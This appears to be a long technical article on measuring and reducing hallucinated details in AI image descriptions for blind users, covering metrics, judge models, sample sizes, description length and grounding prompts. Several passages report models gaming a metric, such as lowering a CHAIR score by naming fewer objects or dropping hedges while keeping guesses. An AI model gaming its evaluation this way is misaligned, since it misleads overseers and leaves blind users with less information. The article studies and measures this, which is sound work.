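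Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a model trained to lower its CHAIR score can do so by naming fewer objects. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 work by Jung and colleagues, which found that methods for reducing hallucination tend to reduce coverage as they improve accuracy.

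Nguyen and colleagues combine the two into one score based on F1, a kind of average that is high only if both numbers are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

Precision is the share of named objects that are in the image, or one minus CHAIRi. The old prompt has a precision of 90% and a coverage of 54%, so its F1 is 67.5%. The new one has 100% and 20%, so its F1 is 33%. A combined score is useful for training, which works by improving a single number, but it gives equal weight to inventing objects and leaving them out. A prompt with 54% precision and 90% coverage would also score 67.5%, although almost half of the objects it named would be invented. Developers should therefore report precision and coverage separately.

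A tester who measures coverage with a short list of details for each photo should count only correct mentions. If the list for the ibuprofen photo contains the drug, the strength, the expiry date and the bottle's position, the description covers one of the four items. It gives a strength and a position, but both are wrong.

### What a judge model gets and returns

A judge model usually receives the image, the text to check and written instructions. Its output can take several forms:

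- A score. The judges in HalDec-Bench, a test described below, see the image and one sentence and return a number from 0 to 100 for how correct the sentence is.
- Marked passages. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), the judges see the image, the question and the answer, some of them with six worked examples. They mark each unsupported passage and give a probability that it is wrong.
- A preference. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the judge sees an image and two captions of the same person and returns "Model A", "Model B" or "TIE". Its instructions put accuracy first and detail third.

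A judge can also label individual claims as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell, as a human labeller would. This method is best for comparing prompts because the per-claim and per-description rates can be calculated directly from the labels, and a person can check any label.

### How well judges agree with people

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the largest test so far of judges on image descriptions. Ten models wrote about 93,000 sentences describing photos from COCO and pictures from the web, and another 11,000 sentences came from prompts for AI-generated pictures. Human annotators marked each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. Several votes and a review by the researchers settled the labels, and the test leaves out sentences labelled unknown. GPT-5 made a mistake in 6.5% of its sentences and ShareGPT, an older open model, in 26.6%.

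The judges then scored each sentence on its own. The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect judgement gives 100. The table shows some of the judges and captioning models, and the last column is the average over eight captioning models.

| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | Average |
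|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| TripletCLIP | 50.7 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

The better a model describes images, the harder its remaining mistakes are to find. Judges released since then are probably stronger, but so are the models they check. Some of the judges' apparent failures may also be annotators' mistakes. In a recheck of 539 sentences, the researchers found 97% of the labels correct. A 3% labeling error rate matters little for ShareGPT but a good deal for GPT-5, which made mistakes in only 6–7% of sentences.

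TripletCLIP, an image-text matching model related to CLIP, did little better than guessing. That is a reason to be wary of the metrics Feng and colleagues proposed to replace CHAIR, because those metrics use CLIP to compare sentences with parts of the image.

Judges also overrate their own descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge overall but hardly better than chance on its own captions. Those captions were difficult for every judge, but GPT-5 did better than Gemini on them, as it did on few others. GPT-4o scored its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama 4's. The judge should therefore come from a different company than the model that writes the descriptions.

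All the judges were weak at detecting wrong counts and errors about which way something faces. GPT-4o and Llama 4 also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct, even though the models saw each sentence alone. Saito and colleagues suggest that this is because opening sentences are more generic and the models have seen many like them in training.

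Averaging several scores helps. When Llama 4 judged GPT-4o's captions ten times, giving its reasons before each score, the average reached an AUROC of 75.0, compared with 71.1 for a single run. Averaging the scores of two different models usually helped too. Judges are much worse at identifying the exact words that are wrong. Even when told that a sentence contained a mistake, the best of four judges scored only about 24% for marking the right words.

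### Turning a judge's flags into a rate

A judge that is right most of the time can still give a badly wrong rate, because most descriptions contain no invented detail and even a few false alarms add up. Let s be the share of faulty descriptions that the judge flags, and f the share of faultless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Suppose s is 80% and f is 10%. If the true rate is 8% with the old prompt and 4% with the new one, the rates measured by the judge will be 15.6% and 12.8%. The new prompt halves the true rate, but the measured rate falls by less than a fifth.

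A developer can estimate s and f by labelling some of the descriptions by hand, and then work backwards to the true rate. In the example, (15.6 − 10) ÷ 70 gives 8% again. Each prompt needs its own estimates, because the judge may detect mistakes more reliably in the style that one prompt produces. The hand-labelled sample should also include descriptions that the judge did not flag, so that the developer can count the mistakes it missed.

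The wording of the judge's instructions can change the result as much as the choice of judge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 900 answers to text questions, each with a short reference answer. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of one model's 300 answers when the instructions treated anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, and 20 when they asked for contradictions and false claims instead.

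For images, the lesson applies to judges given a reference caption or a list of objects. Without a clear instruction, such a judge may repeat CHAIR's mistake and flag every true detail that the reference leaves out. It is better to give the judge the image. But the second set of instructions does not fully suit image descriptions, because it accepts anything true, including a lucky guess at a brand name that the photo does not show.

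### Judges that prefer the richer answer

Asking a judge model which of two prompts' descriptions is better may not show which prompt causes less hallucination. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that judges hardly use the image when they compare descriptions. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences in 66.5% of cases with the image and in 65.5% without it.

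The judges mostly picked the answer that offered more information. In one example, the question was about a park's name. One answer correctly said the name was not visible, while the other gave a name and said it was written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model replied that the image did not show the park's name when asked directly.

Zou and colleagues measured the effect by comparing how often judges agreed with people when people preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. The gap was 59 percentage points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the two answers equally long reduced the gaps only to 45 and 34, so trimming the longer description isn't enough. People preferred the more informative answer about two times in three, which hid the problem. In a balanced set, the judges' accuracy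 fell to around 55%.

These are older models, but the bias directly disadvantages a prompt that gets a model to state what it cannot see. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version. Checking claims one at a time avoids having the judge choose between two answers.

### A procedure for comparing two prompts

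1. Choose the test images before writing the new prompt, and use the same ones for both prompts. Keep a separate set for trying out wordings.
2. Use one exact model version. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues name theirs as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because a name like "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. If the provider does not offer fixed versions, run both prompts on the same day, alternating between them. Keep the image size, the length limit and all other settings the same.
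3. Run each prompt several times on every image, perhaps three, because the model chooses its words partly by chance.
4. Remove anything that shows which prompt produced a description, shuffle the descriptions and label them. If a judge does the first pass, have people label a random sample as well.
5. Compare the prompts image by image, as explained below.
6. Report the per-description rate, the per-claim rate, coverage, average length and the number of abstentions for each prompt.

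In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the rate was 45 in 550, or 8.2%, but another 550 photos of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small percentages, gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.2% to 10.8%. This interval is too narrow, because the photos came from only 20 people, and one person's photos tend to resemble each other.

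The same method is useful for rare, dangerous errors. If a tool misreads no doses in 100 descriptions of medicine labels, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

### How many images a comparison needs

Suppose a developer hopes that a new prompt will cut the per-description rate from 8% to 4%, and tests each prompt on a different set of images. The usual formula for the number of images per prompt is

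n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist. With 0.08 and 0.04 this gives 7.85 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 images per prompt and 1,100 in total. Telling 8% from 6% would take about 2,550 per prompt. A test on 50 images cannot settle either question.

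Using the same images for both prompts needs fewer photos. Some images are so blurred that the model invents something under either prompt, and many are so clear that it never does. These images don't help to decide between the prompts, so the test uses only those where the results differ. Suppose 550 images give these results:

| | New prompt: nothing invented | New prompt: something invented |
|---|---|---|
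| Old prompt: nothing invented | 499 | 7 |
| Old prompt: something invented | 29 | 15 |

The old prompt's rate is 44 in 550, or 8%, and the new prompt's is 22 in 550, or 4%. Their results differ on 36 images, and the new prompt did better on 29 of them. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 36 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 29 to 7, in either direction, would happen about 3 times in 10,000. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues also used to compare instructions for judges. With this much overlap between the prompts' errors, about 320 images would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

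McNemar's test takes one result per image and prompt, so three runs on 200 images do not count as 600 images. A developer with several runs can use the bootstrap instead. The software picks 200 images at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of each image together. It then calculates the difference between the two prompts' rates. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If a few people took most of the photos, the software should pick people at random instead of images.

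### What spoils a comparison

- One prompt produces longer descriptions. If 1 claim in 100 is invented, about 5% of five-claim descriptions will contain an invented detail, but so will 18% of twenty-claim descriptions. The per-claim rate shows whether the model has become less accurate or has only said more. The next section covers tests that keep the length equal.
- The judge favours long or informative text, or comes from the same company as the model it is judging.
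- One prompt makes the model decline more often. Its rate will fall even if the descriptions it does give are no better, so abstentions need their own count.
- The model saw the test images in training. When Rohrbach and colleagues moved to a harder set of images, the share of captions with an absent object rose for three of four models, for example from 8.4% to 11.3%. For the fourth it fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, partly because its object detector had trained on some of those images. In a comparison of prompts, both sides have this advantage, but a model that already knows the pictures may make too few mistakes for a better prompt to show its worth. New photos that have never been online avoid the problem.
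- The developer tries many prompts and reports the best. If ten new prompts are all exactly as good as the old one, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false result, the chance that at least one appears to differ is about 40%. The winner therefore needs a second test on images that played no part in choosing it.

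## Choosing how much detail to ask for

A prompt's wording largely determines how long a description will be. "Describe this image in detail" may produce a hundred words, while "What is this?" may produce one line. The longer description gives the listener more information, but it is also more likely to include details that aren't in the image. How much detail a developer should ask for depends on how quickly errors accumulate as descriptions get longer.

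### How errors add up

Suppose each claim in a description has the same probability p of being invented, and the claims are independent of each other. One claim is right with probability 1 − p, so all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one invented detail is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Claims in the description | 1% of claims invented | 2% invented | 5% invented |
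|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 39.7% | 72.3% |

If a model gets 98% of its claims right, four in ten of its 25-claim descriptions would still include something false. To make those descriptions as likely to be free of errors as the four-claim ones, the developer would have to cut the error rate per claim from 2% to about 0.3%.

Real errors are not independent. A model that invents a kettle may go on to invent its colour, and blurred photos lead to more errors than sharp ones. Suppose the model invents nothing in half the photos and 4% of its claims in the other half. The average is still 2%, but only 32% of the 25-claim descriptions would contain an invented detail, because the errors fall in fewer descriptions. The formula tends to overstate how many descriptions are faulty and understate how many errors each faulty one contains.

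### Whether later details are less reliable

The formula also doesn't account for later claims usually being less reliable than earlier ones. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that most invented objects appeared towards the end of a description. They attributed this to mistakes and uncertainties that build up as the model writes and lead its description away from the image.

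Newer models show the same pattern, though less strongly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six small open models describe 5,000 COCO images. For the three models from 2023, a randomly picked invented object came later in its caption than a randomly picked real one 83% to 89% of the time. For the three newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the figure was 72% to 77%. If position made no difference, it would be 50%.

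*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, August 2026) measures how quickly the hallucination rate rises as descriptions get longer. In the test, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, described 400 COCO images with the prompt "Describe this image in detail." The software stopped it after 64, 80 or 128 tokens.

| Limit | Average length | Captions naming an absent object | Share of named objects that are absent |
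|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |

The model always chose the most likely next word, so each shorter caption is essentially the beginning of the longer one. If the captions name objects at a steady rate, these figures imply that 11% of the objects named in the first 64 tokens were not in the image, compared with about 28% of those named later. The added length still explains most of the rise in faulty captions. If the later text had been as accurate as the early text, the share of faulty captions would have risen from 28% to about 43%, not 51%. The drop in accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest, because CHAIR produces more false positives on detailed captions.

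There are two main explanations for why later details are worse, and they have different consequences for prompts. The first is that the model relies more and more on its own text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) propose this as a hypothesis in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, although *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites it as a finding. They had LLaVA-NeXT describe images "in a very detailed manner" and asked people to label the objects it invented. The probability the model assigned to an object while writing barely distinguished real objects from invented ones (AUROC 57.5, where guessing gives 50). When they asked the same model about each object separately ("Is there a … in the photo?"), the AUROC rose to 81.4, so the model often had enough evidence to reject an object it had just described.

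Chen and colleagues suggest that order may also matter. Models tend to mention large, obvious things first and small, unclear ones last, so the end of a caption may contain more hallucinations because its subjects are harder to see. To test this, they told models to start with the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see" elements. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption along with the small objects. The strength of the effect varied between models.

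If small details are unreliable because they are hard to see, describing them first won't help, but leaving them out or taking a closer photo will. If they are unreliable because of the text before them, asking about them separately should work better than leaving them to the end of a long description. Both causes probably contribute. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the picture with a plain grey one and checked whether the model would still choose each invented word after the same text. It did for some words, which must have come from the text, but not for others.

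### Short and long prompts compared

Nguyen and colleagues directly compared requests for short and long captions. They gave two prompts of each kind to InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl and scored the models' captions of COCO images with CHAIR. The first percentage in each cell is the share of captions that name an absent object, and the second is the share of named objects that are absent.

| Prompt | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl |
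|---|---|---|
| "Generate a short caption of the image." | 3.13% / 2.43% | 60.55% / 22.81% |
| "Create a textual summary for the image." | 6.51% / 4.95% | 61.33% / 22.98% |
| "Provide a detailed description of the image." | 60.91% / 27.01% | 71.39% / 26.03% |
| "Create a detailed textual summary for the image." | 59.11% / 25.80% | 66.31% / 24.25% |

With InstructBLIP, asking for a detailed description instead of a short caption raised the share of captions that named an absent object from 3.13% to 60.91%. Asking for detail made the captions longer and the model much less accurate about each object. Naming more objects can't explain a jump that large on its own. In the short captions, 2.43% of named objects were absent, and at that rate a caption would have to name about 38 objects to have a 61% chance of including an absent one.

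With mPLUG-Owl, the same change raised the share only from 60.55% to 71.39%, because the share was already high for its "short" captions. The model may not have followed the request to be brief. The comparison does not include caption lengths, but we can use the formula above to estimate the number of objects per caption from the two rates. InstructBLIP mentioned about 1.3 objects with the short prompt and 3.0 with the detailed one. mPLUG-Owl mentioned about 3.6 and 4.2, so its short captions were probably not much shorter than its long ones. Developers should check that a model follows a request for brevity before relying on it.

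Both models date from 2023. There appears to be no similar published test on models released in 2026, so the size of the effect in current tools is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used a detailed prompt throughout. CHAIR flagged as hallucinated 15% to 21% of the objects named by their three newer models, compared with 23% to 26% for the three from 2023. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and the models tested are much smaller than those behind most commercial apps.

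Better models make fewer mistakes, but a longer description is still more likely to contain one. In HalDec-Bench, the test of judge models described in the previous section, GPT-5 made a mistake in 6.5% of its sentences. If the mistakes were independent, a description of three sentences would contain at least one mistake 18% of the time, and a description of ten sentences 49% of the time.

### Low rates that come from saying less

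Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much coverage a model loses when its training rewards only a low CHAIR score. They used software to score InstructBLIP's captions and trained the model to make high-scoring captions more likely. In one version the score depended only on CHAIR, while in the other it also depended on coverage, through the F1 score explained in the previous section.

| Training | Coverage | Share of named objects that are absent | Captions naming an absent object |
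|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 27.1% | 60.9% |
| Rewarded for CHAIR alone | 20.6% | 6.3% | 14.4% |
| Rewarded for CHAIR and coverage | 70.2% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The two trained versions have nearly the same error rates, but in a picture with ten listed objects, the one rewarded for CHAIR alone would mention about two, and the other would mention seven.

The last row also shows that InstructBLIP could cover nearly as many real objects without inventing most of the false ones. Retraining shortened its captions from an average of 110 tokens to 81, but they lost hardly any real objects. One original caption started with a skier in a red jacket on a snowy slope, then added a snowboarder, a group of spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift, none of which were there. The retrained model described the skier, the slope and the poles. A developer who can only change the prompt can't count on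 the same result, because the training adjusted the model using thousands of scored captions.

Training can also shorten descriptions by accident. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the preferred examples were about half as long as the rejected ones. The trained model's captions were more than 70% shorter than the original model's, so they contained fewer invented details but also much less information.

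Lee and colleagues measured coverage by writing about 50 multiple-choice questions for each image, on everything from its main subject to the texture of a table, and having a language model answer them using only the caption. This method could work for blind users' photos too. Of the eight models they compared, Idefics2-8B had the most accurate captions, with 85.2% of its claims correct, but scored only 13.4% for coverage. GPT-4V scored 78.6% for accuracy and 52.6% for coverage. Both models were asked for a very detailed description in the same words, but Idefics2 answered briefly.

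A shorter description can hold as much information as a longer one if the missing text was padding. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares two versions of a small model, one trained on more concise data. That version's captions were 59% shorter and had 19% fewer invented mentions, while its score on a test of coverage rose very slightly. The paper attributes the drop in inventions to brevity and describes the two models' accuracy per character as similar. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which imply that invented mentions per character nearly doubled. A likely reason is that the shorter captions made more claims per line. Halving the words may remove far fewer than half the claims, so developers should count claims as well as words.

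### Comparing prompts at equal length

If a new prompt produces fewer errors and shorter descriptions, the developer needs to know whether the model has become more accurate or only describes less. Sandhu and colleagues faced this problem when they modified LLaVA. They retrained a few of its components and lowered the probability of object words whenever those components gave little weight to the image. In the main test, this cut the share of faulty captions from 37.0% to 23.0%. But the average caption shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and coverage fell from 78% to 70%.

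Sandhu and colleagues then gave both versions the same token limits. At 64 tokens, 28.0% of the original model's captions were faulty, compared with 21.5% of the modified model's. At 128 tokens, the original model's rate rose to 51.3%, while the modified model's stayed at 21.5%. The improvement therefore did not come only from the original model being allowed to write more. Still, the modified model wrote much shorter captions, averaging 27.9 words against 49.5 at the 64-token limit. The researchers acknowledge this difference and name a fully length-matched test with human ratings as the most important missing check.

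A developer can get closer to equal lengths when comparing prompts:

- Add the same request to both prompts, such as "Write three sentences", and check that the average number of claims really is similar.
- Label both sets of descriptions in full, then compare only the first five claims of each. This shows whether the new prompt makes the early, most important claims more accurate, but it ignores everything after them.
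- Compare descriptions of the same image only if their numbers of claims differ by less than, say, 20%. This leaves fewer images to compare, and they may not be typical of the whole set.

Comparing descriptions of equal length helps show whether a wording makes the model more accurate. But users will hear the descriptions at their natural length, so the developer should also report the error rate and coverage without matching lengths. A prompt that only shortens descriptions can still be the better choice if the details it removes were of little use.

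### What "for a blind person" asks for

Many developers would naturally tell the model that its listener is blind. The DAISY Consortium, an international organisation that promotes accessible publishing, tested how this affects the text. For DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, testers gave pictures from an open science textbook to versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, without the surrounding text. They tried three kinds of prompt:

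- "write alt text";
- a general request, such as "describe this image for a blind person";
- a longer prompt that asked for a "concise image description for accessibility purposes" and included a one-sentence example.

The longest prompt produced the shortest and clearest descriptions from all three services. "Write alt text" produced medium-length descriptions, and asking for a description of the image for a blind person usually produced the most detailed and interpretive ones.

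In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash described a photo of a toad. With the longest prompt, it wrote "A green toad sits on a concrete surface." With "write alt text", it wrote 73 words, naming the species as a European green toad and describing its skin as glistening in the sunlight. The version for a blind person was about as long, at 74 words, but differed in tone, calling the toad "plump" and its body "rounded and squat".

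The two long texts also disagree about whether the light comes from the left or the right. DAISY's list of errors includes a description that put a light source on the right instead of the left. The direction of the light would hardly matter to most readers of a biology textbook, so the extra detail added an error and almost no useful information.

The short description, "A green toad", is also flawed because it leaves out the spots. The publisher's own alt text says that the toad is light-coloured and covered in bright green spots, which may be the reason for the picture. A word limit doesn't specify which of the toad's features matter.

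DAISY calls its results a snapshot. The testers did not count errors for each prompt, and they used older models. The longest prompt differed from the others by both asking for a concise text and giving an example, so the test can't show which of these shortened the descriptions. The test does show that mentioning blindness is a poor way to set the length, because the model may take it as a request for more detail. A developer who wants a short description for a blind listener should explicitly ask for a short text and say that the listener is blind.

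### Why some people want long descriptions

Short descriptions leave out details, and blind people can't glance at the picture to see what is missing. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision people compared human and AI narration of the same videos, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human version in 15 of 28 comparisons, for its flow and concise phrasing, and the AI version in 13. The AI did best on travel, nature and instructional videos with a lot to see, where participants valued its exhaustive lists of objects, settings and on-screen text.

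The right length also depends on the task. *SceneScout* (2025) tested a system that describes street-level photos to blind people. Participants preferred short or medium descriptions for previewing a route, and medium or long ones for exploring an area. They wanted to adjust the length according to how much time they had, how well they knew the place and why they were going there.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found similar differences between people using the same app. One participant, who was judging the look of objects such as a mug, often found the first description insufficient and asked about details like the size of the handle compared with the body. Another found it extra work to ask questions after a short description and preferred apps that gave more information without being asked.

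Long answers also have drawbacks. A listener usually has to wait for the one useful line, which a sighted reader could find by skimming. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The app's responses were typically more than ten times as long as what the participants had written, and it had no setting to shorten them. Participants wanted to be able to switch to shorter answers when they were in a hurry.

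Cutting details without telling the user causes a different problem. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), an AI described only some panels of a scientific figure, which confused a blind scientist who had no other access to the missing ones. Other blind and low-vision participants found dense descriptions hard to follow. One wanted the meaning of a figure before its appearance, so that he could build a mental picture and then correct it.

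### Deciding which details to include

An extra detail is worth including if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. Suppose a true detail is worth one unit to the listener and a false one costs h units. Including it pays if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × h, or h < (1 − p) ÷ p

If 2% of such details are invented, asking for them helps on balance as long as a false one does less than 49 times as much harm as a true one does good. At 10%, the limit is 9 times, and at 28%, the estimate for the later part of LLaVA's captions, it is about 2.6 times. Nobody can measure the harm and benefit exactly, but the comparison explains why the best length differs between photos. The colour of a distant wall is of little use, so even a small risk of error may not be justified. Knowing the dose on a medicine label helps a lot, but a false one could be dangerous, so the error rate needs to be very low.

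### A short answer first, with more on request

The prompt might read, "In one or two short sentences, name the main subject and any large text." The app then offers a button for more detail or lets the user ask a question. This suits people who only want to know which tin they are holding, and it limits how many unreliable details they hear.

Suppose an app gives a short answer with 4 claims, a longer answer adds 25 more, and users ask for the longer one a quarter of the time. If 2% of claims are invented, users would hear at least one invented detail in about 17% of cases. If the app always gave a 25-claim description, they would hear one in about 40% of cases.

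A short first answer relies on users knowing there is something to ask about. If it says "a birthday card on a table" and leaves out the cheque beside it, the user may never ask about the cheque. In the VisionPal study, answers to follow-up questions were wrong much more often than first descriptions. A short first answer therefore means people hear error-prone details less often, but it doesn't make those details more accurate. The button for more detail should send a specific request, such as "Describe the other objects and where they are", because "Tell me more" doesn't specify what is missing or when to stop.

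### A word limit

A limit such as "Use at most 40 words" is easy to write, and software can check whether the model followed it. The number should be a maximum, not a target. If a prompt asks for 100 words about a photo of a white mug on a plain table, the model will run out of visible facts long before 100 words and have to fill the rest with guesses, moods or repetition.

The length limit belongs in the prompt, where the model can plan sentences to fit it. The separate setting that stops the model after a fixed number of tokens can cut off a description in the middle of an address. Developers can still use that setting as a backstop by placing it well above the expected length.

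A word limit doesn't control what the model leaves out. Forty words are enough to describe a mug but not a bus timetable, and the model may use them on the colour of the timetable's frame. When the tool can't fit everything in, the description should mention the omission, for example by ending with "The photo also contains a table of times", so that the listener knows there is more to ask for.

### A list of required content

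The best way to guard against the model leaving out something important is to list what the description should cover. For a packaged product, the prompt could ask for the type of product, brand, variety, size, expiry date and any warnings. For a room, it could ask for the exits, the people and anything on the floor.

Lists work only when the developer knows roughly what the photo will show. A product list is useless for a photo of a street, and even for a product it may leave out something the user wanted to check, such as a dent in a tin. A general app can ask the model to identify the type of photo first and then follow the matching list, but if the model gets the type wrong, it will report the wrong details.

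A prompt that lists the details to include can also cause hallucinations. A model told to give the expiry date may make one up if the date is on the other side of the packet, so the prompt must allow it to say that a detail isn't visible.

These methods can be combined. A shopping app might give the product type, brand and variety in at most 25 words, and read out the ingredients only when the user asks. A museum app could start with two sentences about each painting and offer a long description of whatever interests the visitor, since a wrong detail about a painting would do less harm than a wrong ingredient.

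## Telling the model to describe only what is visible

A word limit shortens a description by cutting true and false details alike. Developers therefore often add a grounding instruction, a line in the prompt that tells the model to state only what is visible, hoping the model will leave out mainly false details.

### Four kinds of grounding instruction

These instructions change the probabilities of the words that follow in different ways.

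- A ban on guessing, such as "Describe only what is clearly visible in the image", can make the model more likely to stop or move on to something it has good evidence for. In the kitchen photo from the first section, it helps most before the model writes "On the stove is a". After that, the ban can only shift some probability from "kettle" to a vaguer word such as "shape".
- A request to check each object might include the question "Can I ACTUALLY see this object in the image?" If the model answers straight away, it has no separate step in which to check anything, and the question is just more text that affects its next word. A model that writes out its reasoning first can list the objects and the evidence for each before it starts the description.
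- A narrower subject, such as "focusing on the visible objects", forbids nothing. It makes the names of objects more likely and remarks about mood or backstory less likely.
- In a second pass, the model receives the photo again with its own draft and a request such as "Delete anything the photo does not show." But the draft now contains the word "kettle", which makes "kettle" more likely in the revised version too.

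### What warnings prevented and what they cost

Nguyen and colleagues wrote 11 warnings against hallucination and tested them on InstructBLIP. For each COCO image, they picked one warning at random and put it before the request for a detailed caption.

| | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Captions naming an absent object | 59.1% | 45.1% |
| Share of named objects that are absent | 25.8% | 20.9% |
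| Coverage | 71.3% | 63.1% |

These figures suggest that, for every 100 listed objects in the images, the model originally named about 71 and invented about 25 others. With the warnings, it named about 63 and invented about 17. It therefore lost about one real object for each invented one it avoided, which is worthwhile only where the harm of naming an invented object outweighs the benefit of naming a real one.

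The warnings differ too much for the average to show which wording to copy. One is "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image". Another, "Keep captions focused on the central objects or subjects", would lower coverage even if it didn't improve accuracy. A third asks the model to "Generate captions with certainty, avoiding speculative language". The model could follow this instruction by deleting "appears to be" and keeping the guess, which would leave a blind listener worse off without changing the CHAIR score. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for individual warnings, and they tested the warnings on only one model.

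The reward-trained version of InstructBLIP from the previous section did much better than InstructBLIP did with warnings written in English, and it too worked by adding something to the input. The training left InstructBLIP's own weights unchanged and adjusted 20 artificial tokens that go before the instruction. InstructBLIP can therefore describe images far more accurately when it gets the right input. But these tokens are lists of numbers that do not correspond to words, and a developer would need access to the model's internals to use them.

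### Asking for visible objects

An earlier experiment suggests that a grounding instruction does not necessarily reduce coverage. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares three prompts on 560 images in which people had labelled nearly everything. The first was "Please describe the image in detail." The second added "focusing on the visible objects", and the third also asked for the relationships among them.

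| Model and prompt | Average length | Object coverage | Attribute score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, detail only | 90 words | 70.2% | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, visible objects | 91 words | 71.4% | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o, objects and relationships | 108 words | 72.8% | 2.58 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B, detail only | 153 words | 69.4% | 2.45 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B, visible objects | 154 words | 70.9% | 2.53 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B, objects and relationships | 179 words | 72.9% | 2.59 |

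Asking for visible objects raised coverage by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 1.5 for LLaVA-Next, and hardly changed caption length. When Lu and colleagues generated captions three times with the third prompt, coverage varied by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so these small gains are probably real. The third prompt raised coverage further but also made the captions longer.

This does not show that the added words reduce hallucination. The coverage score measures whether a caption mentions the labelled objects and does not penalize invented ones. An invented object could even earn partial credit, because the software matches nouns by similarity of meaning. The test supports using "focusing on the visible objects" to get fuller descriptions, but a developer would still need to count invented details to find out whether the phrase reduces them.

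### Asking the model to check before it answers

Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on checking in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP on POPE's questions about whether a given object is in a picture. For LLaVA, they added a prompt telling the model to "briefly verify in your mind" that it could see the object, answer yes only if it was clearly visible, and not guess.

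POPE has three sets of questions. The absent objects are random in the easiest set and common things in the middle set. In the hardest set, they are things that often appear with something in the picture, as kettles do with stoves. The table shows how many of LLaVA's wrong answers the prompt corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

| Absent objects in the questions | Questions | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
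|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,910 | 88 | 89 |
| Common | 3,000 | 113 | 91 |
| Often seen with objects in the picture | 3,000 | 198 | 92 |

The prompt turned about 90 correct answers wrong in every set, but it corrected more wrong answers as the questions got harder. It produced no net gain on the easiest questions and a net gain of 106 correct answers on the hardest.

Most of the change came from the model answering "no" more often. In the hardest set, the share of "yes" answers fell by 8.8 percentage points. The model recognised 83.6% of the objects that were in the pictures, down from 89.6%. Half of the 3,000 questions are about such objects, so the model missed 90 more of them, which accounts for nearly all of the 92 spoiled answers. For a blind person who asks whether there is a step ahead, a false "no" can be worse than a false "yes".

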